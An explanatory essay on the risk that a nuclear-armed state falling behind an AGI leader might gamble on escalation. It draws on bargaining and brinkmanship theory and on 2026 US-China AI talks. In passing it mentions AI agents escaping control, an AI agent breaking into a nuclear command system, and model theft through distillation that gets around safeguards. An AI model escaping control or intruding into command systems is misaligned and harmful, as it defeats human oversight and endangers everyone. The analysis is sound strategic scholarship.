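# Would a nuclear-armed state accept falling behind an AGI leader, or gamble on escalation?

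## The situation: a nuclear-armed state falling behind an AGI leader

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about whether any current system qualifies. The United States and China are closest to building it, and both have nuclear weapons, as do Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Suppose one state, the leader, is ahead in AGI, and its advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, the laggard, grows every year. The laggard's economy, armed forces and influence all fall further behind, but it can still destroy the leader's cities, so invading it would be enormously risky. Would its government accept the decline, or would it use the danger of nuclear war to try to stop it?

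### What AGI might change, and what it might leave alone

AGI's military effects depend partly on its economic effects. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out the reasoning of those who want their country to win the race. They argue that AGI could automate most or all labour, and that large groups of AGI systems working together could speed up research and technology. The leading state could then use its far larger and more inventive economy to build military strength.

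Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the military advantages of AGI using a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who imagines a "country of geniuses" in every data centre. Its owner could use it to develop hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, give each of millions of combat drones the skill of an ace pilot, and assign a hundred million first-rate codebreakers to attack a rival's cyber defences. These advantages would also bring influence. A state that arms its clients better wins more proxy wars, and a state whose firms supply technology that everyone needs gets its way more often without fighting.

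It is uncertain how fast any of this would happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because armies would still need large numbers of physical weapons, which take time to manufacture. The size of the lead also matters. Advanced AI might let the leader dominate a rival that has only today's systems but give it little decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. A laggard that stays close may therefore lose much less than one that falls far behind.

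A state far behind in AI might still keep a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence (AI far beyond the human level) to end this ability by finding a rival's weapons with better sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that he is right. Nuclear weapons are old and simple technology, and the American ones are not on any network that a hacker could enter directly. Submarines hide under hundreds of feet of water, and physics limits how much usable engine noise reaches a distant sensor through churning sea. An attacker would also have to defeat land-based missiles, bombers and submarines together. Goldstein and Salib concede that the systems that transmit launch orders look more vulnerable.

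The laggard would respond too. It could give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile at home, which no missile defence could stop. Each of these measures makes an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

A surviving nuclear deterrent protects a state's territory better than its interests abroad. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans would not fight a nuclear war over Ukraine and Moscow knew it. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the AGI race, then, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. Any laggard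 would be in the same position if its rival's advantage were sub-nuclear, meaning superiority in economy, conventional arms, cyber operations or influence that leaves the laggard able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Four terms for the ways it could turn violent

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, even though no attack on it is imminent. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, for example, to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons later.

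A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. In June 1967 Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai. Most writers treat this as the standard case, although some dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. A state falling behind an AGI leader has a preventive motive if it sees the leader's economy pulling away, and a pre-emptive one if it fears an imminent disarming strike.

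Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war to make the other side give way. In October 1962 President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba after the Soviet Union placed missiles there. The blockade made an uncontrolled clash more likely, and Moscow withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

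The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the safer it becomes to start smaller conflicts, an idea now called the stability–instability paradox. The usual example is the Kargil conflict of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the two armies fought for weeks without either state widening the war. With AGI the paradox favours the leader. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to pick proxy fights with impunity, and the laggard could lose every one of them while each stayed well below the point at which it would use nuclear weapons.

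### Who the laggard might be

China is the obvious candidate for the state that falls behind, though estimates of how far it trails the United States vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

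Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 points on a widely used index and the best Chinese model 47, and warned that the lag could grow to nine months. Neither report is conclusive. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a small difference in score can correspond to many months of work. The index that Tom's Hardware used had just changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat.

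Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. A Chinese model can come close on the day of its release and then slip when the next American models appear, so the average lag in months is the better guide. Even that average may understate the gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to allow for this.

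China stays this close with far less hardware. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also gain by copying proven methods and by buying training data once it is cheap. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such fast following.

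No Russian laboratory has released a model near the frontier, and Western sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. Russia can therefore use these models, but it would still need the computing power to run them at scale.

The order is reversed for nuclear warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States about 3,700 and China about 600. China had been adding about 100 a year, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. An AGI leader would find it very hard to disarm Russia. China has fewer warheads to hide, so better sensors threaten it more, but its nuclear position improves each year it waits.

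The United States could itself be the laggard, as it is in Goldstein and Salib's example.

### What the laggard can do

The lagging state's mildest option is to accommodate the AGI leader by accepting a smaller role abroad, bargaining for access to the new technology and relying on its nuclear arsenal to protect its own territory.

The lagging state can also try to catch up, honestly or by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach levels two to three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Competitors can therefore steal a finished model, if they have the skill to use it. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is cheaper still. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of using it against American models in aggressive, targeted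 campaigns. Catching up may be getting harder. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia.

A laggard could also sabotage the leader's data centres with malicious code or, at greater risk, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think either attack would plausibly halt work at a given site almost at once, and they doubt that anyone can currently prevent such attacks by a well-resourced state. Some strategists expect this threat to deter any bid for sole dominance, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that is behind in AI may still be capable of sabotage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart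 (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers had a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The leader would still have better tools. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, significantly below the newest frontier models.

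The lagging state could also go beyond sabotage to brinkmanship or war. It might provoke a crisis over territory it cares about, or over AI development itself, and let the danger rise until the leader makes concessions. Or it might attack chip factories and data centres with conventional forces or, at the extreme, use nuclear weapons.

These options are connected. A state may fire a missile at a data centre as an act of sabotage, but the state it hits may see the strike as the start of a war. A leader that blocks chips, distillation and theft leaves its rival with only accommodation or the dangerous options.

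### The argument for escalation

The case that a laggard would choose danger has five premises:

1. The laggard expects the gap to widen.
2. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint once it is far ahead.
3. Waiting weakens the laggard's hand.
4. The end state that the laggard expects looks existential: it would end the state, the regime or its power to decide its own affairs.
5. Nuclear risk could stop the decline at a price the laggard's leaders can bear.

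Together, these five premises imply that the lagging state should take the risk soon. The argument depends on all five. A government that expects to catch up has a reason to wait, and one that trusts the leader, or thinks it could survive decline, has a reason to settle.

Current evidence on whether the gap will widen is mixed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. AI systems that help build their successors would also favor whoever starts with the better ones. Even if the lag stays at seven months, the gap in capability grows if progress speeds up. But each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, while followers can copy, so catching up may stay easier than pulling away. Whether or not the gap widens, the argument depends on what the lagging state's leaders believe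 about it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes how many Americans think China is catching up or even winning, despite a year of evaluations that show it behind. Chinese leaders may misjudge the gap too.

The laggard has little to reassure it that the leader would show restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible where a state will not, or cannot, commit in advance to not using AGI for domination. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development for safety's sake, also wants to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". In a post on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic describes one in which America has defended its advantage in computing power and tightened export controls further. The views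 of one company and its head do not bind any government, but a planner in Beijing could still fairly conclude that the leader has no stopping point in mind.

Whether waiting weakens a lagging state depends on the state. Russia has little prospect of closing the gap in AI and already has a full-sized arsenal, so it gains little from delay. China's arsenal is growing while its AI position may be slipping, and its government could reasonably prefer a crisis in 2030 to one now. It would have less reason to wait if it came to believe that the leader's sensors would be able to find its missiles before then.

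Goldstein and Salib's conclusion challenges the claim that the end state looks existential. If deterrence holds, the loser of the race keeps its territory, and a state can give up a great deal abroad without ceasing to exist. But a regime that bases its legitimacy on national revival, or that fears foreign influence over its own population, could see a threat to its survival in losses that an outsider would call a reduced role in the world.

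Nuclear pressure works only if the leader can meet the laggard's demand and the laggard can verify that it has. In 1962 American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba. A laggard that demanded a halt to AI development would need a similar way to check, such as inspectors inside the leader's data centres, and it would need the halt to last after the crisis had passed.

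## Why a declining state might fight now rather than later

A government with no wish for war and no urgent quarrel may still conclude that it should fight this year if it believes that the same war would go worse for it in five years, or that by then it would have to give way without fighting. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy treated this preventive motive as one of several pressures towards war. He argued that it grows stronger when leaders expect a deep and rapid decline, think a later war is likely anyway, and still have a good chance of winning now.

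In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that the states that start great wars are usually strong ones whose leaders expect a steep decline. A. F. K. Organski had instead pointed to the rising challenger in his older power-transition theory. Copeland considered a state most dangerous when it has a powerful military but a weaker economic and technological base, because its leaders see no way to recover once decline begins. Russia, which has a full-sized nuclear arsenal but no frontier AI laboratory, comes closer to this description than China does.

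### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

Decline alone does not explain why a state would fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, a country that would beat its neighbour Weakville in four wars out of five. Splitting the disputed goods roughly 80–20 would give each country about what it could expect to win by fighting and spare both the damage of war, so even Weakville, with its small share, would have no reason to attack.

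In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) showed that settlements both sides prefer to war exist under very broad conditions. He found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. Governments conceal their strength and bluff about their resolve, so they misjudge one another. Sometimes one side also has no way to bind itself to the bargain, which is known as the commitment problem.

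Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why a declining state might fight now. The declining state could still do fairly well in a war today, so to avoid one, its rival has to offer at least as much as the declining state could win by fighting. If the rival cannot hand over that much at once, it has to promise the rest for later. But once the declining state is weaker, its threat to fight will count for less, and the rival will do better by withholding what it promised. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rival is certain to want to break its promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it fights while it can still gain something by fighting.

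War can break out even if neither government is greedy or foolish. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* stresses that both states would like to agree on a guarantee from the rising state. But both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

Powell found the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over things that confer future power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced computer chips are a modern case. A leader that sells chips to a laggard to keep the peace strengthens it for the next round of bargaining, but refusing to sell them speeds up the laggard's decline, which might start a war.

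### An illustration with numbers

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two states compete for a prize worth 1 a year, made up of markets, influence and territory abroad. Governments care somewhat less about the future than the present, so each year's prize counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The whole stream is worth V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war gets all of it.

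For the laggard, a war is worth

pV − (1 − p)E − c

where p is its chance of winning, E is the harm of being dominated if it loses, and c is what the war costs it.

Peace depends on what the leader can offer. This year it can give up the entire prize, worth 1, and no more. Next year it will take as much as it can get away with. Fearon models this behaviour: one state changes the status quo up to the exact point at which the other would just rather put up with it than fight. The laggard will then be left with the better of two options, submitting (worth −E) or fighting with its new, lower chance of winning. So peace is worth at most

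1 + 0.9 × the larger of −E and next year's war value.

Suppose the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.5 this year to 0.2 next year, with E at 0 and c at 3. War now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. War next year would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so the laggard would submit then and get nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, so the laggard fights now.

Both sides could have done better than by fighting. If the leader permanently gave the laggard a quarter of the prize every year, the laggard would have 2.5 instead of 2. The leader would keep 7.5, while a war would give it an even chance of 10, minus its own costs. The leader would gladly promise this, but from next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, because the laggard would no longer be willing to fight over it.

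With these odds and E = 0, the laggard fights whenever war costs it less than 4. If E is 10, so that being dominated is as bad as the whole prize is good, the threshold rises to 8. It rises because the laggard expects certain domination under peace but only risks it in war.

The table shows what happens with other starting points and other rates of decline.

| Laggard's chance of winning, this year → next year | Fights if war costs less than (E = 0) | Fights if war costs less than (E = 10) |
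|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.3 → 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 → 0.45 | never fights | never fights |
| 0.2 → 0.2 | never fights | never fights |

A laggard that stays at 0.2 never fights, even though it is as far behind as the laggard in the first row will be next year. It gains nothing by hurrying, and the leader can always offer it terms slightly better than fighting a war that the laggard would probably lose. Whether the two fight therefore depends on how the gap is changing, since its size only determines how they divide the prize.

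Speed matters as much as size. Suppose the laggard's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over six years, by 0.05 a year. It ends up exactly as weak, but it never fights, whatever war costs. Each year the leader can give up enough of that year's prize to make up for what the laggard loses by waiting one more year. (Real governments may react differently once many small losses have piled up.)

The laggard in the second row has already lost some ground and will accept only half the cost. The preventive motive is therefore strongest when a state first sees its decline coming, since it has little left to fight for once most of the loss has happened.

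So far the laggard has been certain that its chance of winning will fall. Suppose instead that it is unsure but will know by next year, and that if the fall does not come, its chance stays at 0.5 for good. With c = 3 and E = 0, it fights now only if it thinks the fall is more than about 44 percent likely. With E = 10, about 24 percent is enough. A government that dreads domination may therefore go to war over a decline it thinks probably won't happen.

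None of this makes a deliberate nuclear war attractive. If the harm from such a war is 100, the laggard loses at least 95 by starting it, compared with at most 8 by staying at peace. Starting one would make sense only if the laggard put the harm of being dominated above 240, more than twice the harm of the war itself. So the laggard's motive would have to be for risking nuclear war, not for starting one deliberately. A crisis with a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war carries an average loss of 5. If the crisis also offers the same even chance of stopping the laggard's decline, that loss is too great for a laggard with E = 0 but acceptable to one with E = 10. Similarly, in Copeland's theory, declining states take a harder line in crises and tolerate a greater danger that events will run out of control.

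Powell also argues that war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may attack if continuing to deter an enemy would cost more than the expected cost of trying to remove the threat. Suppose a laggard has to spend 0.5 a year on quieter submarines, decoys and spare launch crews to stay ahead of the leader's sensors. The whole stream of spending comes to 5, more than a war costing 4. Removing the threat from a nuclear-armed leader would cost more than 4, but the yearly spending would still make the laggard more willing to take risks.

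### Would AGI shift power fast enough?

The laggard in the example fights because it loses a great deal between one bargain and the next. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND doubts that AI will cause any state such a sudden loss. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly. Even where AI helps, people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods, which can take years. He adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, falling behind in AGI resembles the slow decline in the example, which the laggard can accept without fighting.

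Strange Cities' *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that once AI automates scientific and technical research, military technology could advance much faster, and the leading state could soon outmatch everyone else. A rival that foresaw this might decide that war was its least bad option. The essay also considers a weapon that could wipe out a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Its owner would have a clear incentive to use it, so other states might have an incentive to strike before it was ready.

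These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI could improve slowly almost everywhere and still produce one sudden loss, such as a sensor network that finds most of a laggard's missiles. A laggard might accept years of gradual economic decline and then consider war shortly before that network went into service. Goldstein and Salib's doubts about whether anyone can find submarines are therefore important evidence on Mazarr's side, although they worry more about the systems that carry launch orders.

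History offers little guidance on the economic side. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Ordinary growth changes a country's relative position slowly enough for a rival to adjust. AGI would be an exception only if it automated most labour within a few years in one country and not in the other. China's short lag makes that less likely for now, unless progress speeds up sharply.

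In an earlier article, *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that states usually cause sudden shifts in power on purpose, by investing in their militaries, above all in nuclear weapons. A rival can therefore threaten to attack if the investment goes ahead. If the rival can see what is happening and the threat is believable, the state stops investing and war is avoided. War comes when the rival cannot tell whether the state is investing, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

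An AGI programme is also an investment that a government could slow down, but it differs from the Iraqi case in two ways. First, in Debs and Monteiro's typical case a much stronger state threatens a weak one, whereas here the weaker state would have to threaten the stronger. Its threat is also hard to believe when it could lose 100 in a war fought to avoid a loss of 8. A leader that understands this will probably keep investing. Second, several private companies run the American effort, and they want profits and new medicines as well as government contracts, so the leader would give up much more by stopping than by cancelling a weapon.

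Anyone with satellites can see a large data centre being built, but not a better training method or an unreleased model. Strange Cities predicts that such private information will grow in amount and value as research speeds up. A state might have a real technological advantage but be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale, because doing so would help its rival copy or counter it.

Announcements of military strength don't help much either. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, while Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to compromise. The Japanese knew better than the Russians how good their army was, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so.

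A laggard with poor visibility may miss a real decline and stay at peace, or see one that isn't happening and fight. With E at 10 in the illustration, it would start a war over a false alarm if it thought the decline was only about 24 percent likely. The leader, in turn, doesn't know how much the laggard fears domination or how much risk the laggard's leaders will accept. Fearon shows that a state in this position will often do best to take more than is strictly safe, accepting some chance of war in return for what it gains if the other side gives in.

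### Can the leader bind itself?

States keep many promises that nobody enforces, because they expect to deal with each other again. According to Strange Cities, a state that breaks its word can expect its rivals to retaliate, in the extreme case with nuclear weapons. China could retaliate today by refusing to sell the United States gallium, germanium and rare earths. A leader far enough ahead might no longer need these materials, and China would then lose its means of punishing a broken promise.

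Mazarr would have the United States and China start by formally promising not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would make its promise official doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

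A promise not to attack data centres does little for a lagging state, whose main fear is that the leader will outgrow it without attacking anything. Restraint in using new capabilities comes closer to what it wants. But a leader that planned to dominate later would also behave well now, while misbehaving still had serious consequences, so good behaviour today reveals little about its intentions. Fearon makes a similar point about threats, arguing that a signal is informative only if sending it is so burdensome that a state that didn't mean it might not send it. The most convincing assurance would therefore be one that set the leader back, such as leaving some of its data centres idle, although a later government could switch them back on.

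Resilience, the centre of Mazarr's strategy, requires less trust. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no attacker could expect to cripple it and escape retaliation. He compares this to the secure second-strike capabilities that kept the peace in the Cold War. Mazarr is writing about American security, but a laggard could protect itself in the same way. This would make its fall in the illustration smaller, and the leader could not undo that by breaking a promise. Keeping up would be difficult, however, because a decisive lead would give the leader better tools for finding and breaking into whatever the laggard had hardened, and the laggard would have fewer resources to respond.

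The leader could also offer a share of what AGI produces. Strange Cities recommends sharing power as well as material benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake and would not settle for an income. The leader could also stop payments whenever it liked, as with the quarter share in the illustration. A working copy of an advanced model would be worth more to the laggard because the leader could not take it back. But models quickly become outdated, so the leader would have to keep handing over new ones and give up much of its lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's lead with China.

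The leader could also build the limits into its AI systems by training them to refuse to help subjugate another state, or the two sides could agree on an AI arbiter with authority to enforce a treaty. Strange Cities describes such an arbiter as a possible new way to make commitments where no higher authority exists, but says that we are a long way from being able to trust one. Even with better technology, whoever trains a system could retrain it, and a laggard that inspected one obedient model could not be sure that the leader had no others. An arbiter would still need the power to coerce the leader, and a leader with a decisive advantage would be harder to coerce than any other state.

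AI inspectors might be able to confirm a few agreed facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, without revealing other information. This could stop a laggard from fighting over an imaginary decline, and it would warn it early of a real one. But inspectors can only report a breach, so the laggard would still have to respond. While the two states are close, it can speed up its own programme, cut off the leader's mineral supplies or sabotage a data centre. If the leader gains a decisive lead, those responses may all fail, leaving the laggard with only its nuclear threat. The leader also has reason to hesitate over inspections, because they would show a possible attacker where its most valuable sites are and how they work.

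A surviving nuclear arsenal would still protect the laggard's territory, even if it could not protect its trade or influence. So E, the harm of being dominated, would be much lower than for a disarmed state. The commitment problem is much more serious if the laggard's leaders expect to lose their arsenal as well as their influence.

### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started talking about AI, though mostly about dangers other than one country's lead. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the White House uses the president's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese text uses "AI". Both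 set the next exchange for November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the US-China AI talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He later said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

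Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The details were still open when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according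 to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

These measures could prevent some wars. If an AI agent broke into a nuclear command system, a quick call might persuade the other side that no attack was under way, which would remove a reason to strike first. But the measures do little about the preventive motive, because a human can order the domination of a rival just as a machine can, and a warning channel does not limit how far ahead the leader may get.

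The United States has hardened its policy on keeping its AI lead. The Commerce Department issued new chip curbs three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the summit ended without a major breakthrough. In May, Bessent had said he doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese planner could read that remark as a sign of how Washington will treat any agreement once it feels safely ahead.

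Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allow. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If Chinese leaders stopped believing this, they would have more reason to ask for limits on the United States, but they would be much less able to trust any limits they were offered.

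## How a weaker state can use the risk of nuclear war

A lagging state that doubts the leader's promises still has a nuclear arsenal. But if Beijing threatened to destroy American cities unless American companies stopped training new models, Washington would probably not believe the threat and would carry on.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a state can gain from the risk of a war it would never choose to start. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he described the "threat that leaves something to chance". One of his examples is two men quarrelling in a rowing boat. If one says he will tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row, because they could both drown even if neither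 man intends it.

Governments can raise the risk of nuclear war by putting missile crews on alert, sending warships into disputed waters or fighting a small war close to the other side's nuclear forces. Each makes it slightly more likely that something will happen that neither government ordered. A radar operator might mistake a satellite launch for an attack, or a commander who has lost contact with his superiors might fire on his own authority. A leader who would never accept certain destruction may accept a 1 percent chance of it to get something he badly wants.

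Both sides face the same danger, so Schelling called a nuclear crisis a competition in risk-taking. A state with a smaller economy and a weaker army can win if it will tolerate more danger than its opponent. Leaving the next move to the other side also helps. If a lagging state blockaded Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and kept its ships there, the leader would have to choose between forcing its way through and bargaining. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba left Khrushchev with a similar choice.

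Schelling also distinguished deterrence, threatening an opponent to keep it from doing something, from compellence, threatening it to make it do something. Compellence is usually harder because a state can deter by waiting, but to compel it has to create the danger itself and keep it up until the other side visibly gives way. A laggard only has to deter the leader to avoid conquest, but it has to compel the leader to slow down its AI programme.

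### How conventional strength changes the contest

In the 1980s Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into mathematical models. In a simplified version, two states take turns, and on each turn a state either gives up the prize or stays in and adds a little more risk of nuclear war. Each state has a limit to the risk it will run, called its resolve, which depends on how much it wants the prize and how terrible the war would be for it. Crises happen because neither state knows the other's resolve. If they both knew, the less resolute one would give up at once. The less resolute state sometimes wins because its opponent overestimates its resolve and backs down first. So even if a laggard cares more about the prize than the leader does, this helps it little unless the leader believes it.

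Armies hardly matter in models of this kind, since all either side does is add risk. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, pointed out that theorists had assumed this, and that it fits badly with real crises in which leaders had to trade power against risk. Using more force improves a state's chance of winning a limited war but increases the danger that the war will get out of control. When Powell added this trade-off to his model, he found that a challenger uses less force the more likely it is that the defender is the more resolute side. A big attack on a resolute defender creates a great deal of nuclear danger, which the defender is more willing to accept than the challenger.

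Suppose an AGI leader wants to help an ally seize some islands from the laggard, and has enough drones to take them in a day. By Powell's reasoning, the leader will hold some of the drones back if it thinks the laggard would let the fighting escalate. The laggard can increase this restraint by making even a small attack dangerous. Pakistan has done so against India's larger army by building short-range nuclear missiles for use on the battlefield. Such weapons frighten an attacker partly because they are easier to lose control of.

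Better technology could also weaken the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a limited conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed state, and that one condition is having an option that would succeed without reaching the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. An AGI leader would probably have many such options, such as cutting the power to a naval base or disabling ships without sinking them, and the laggard would have fewer. In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the nuclear danger comes from conventional fighting, which may escalate by accident. If the leader could win within hours, there would be less time for accidents, and a laggard that relied on them would have to create the danger earlier and more deliberately.

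### Wrestling matches and auctions

The political scientist James Fearon applies Schelling's theory to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, whose outcome depends on size, strength and skill. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation, which the other side then also faces, or by suffering limited nuclear damage. The state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so which side cares more about the dispute matters at least as much as which has the stronger army.

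North Korea is his main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but these have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop building its arsenal. If he is right, the wealth that AGI might create would not allow a leader to conquer a nuclear-armed state that had fallen behind either.

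AGI could change this by enabling a state to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no chance to rehearse the attack on real forces. He doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also multiply its decoys or choose its moves at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information about the random process. Submarines that were no longer safe at sea could patrol lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, far from any anti-submarine ship. A cyberattack on launch networks would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

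A perfect missile defence would be harder still, and missiles aren't the only way to deliver a bomb. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and hide them, as traffickers do with drugs. Worries about American missile defences seem to be part of why Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

All of this assumes that the laggard prepares its forces well and in time. Fearon concedes that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are now. He expects the threatened state to respond, but the response may be slow. If the leader's sensors improved within a year and the laggard needed ten years to build quieter submarines, the laggard would be vulnerable for most of a decade. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume that stability also depends on what leaders think AGI can do, whether or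 not they are right. A laggard might therefore take enormous risks to stop a weapon that would not have worked.

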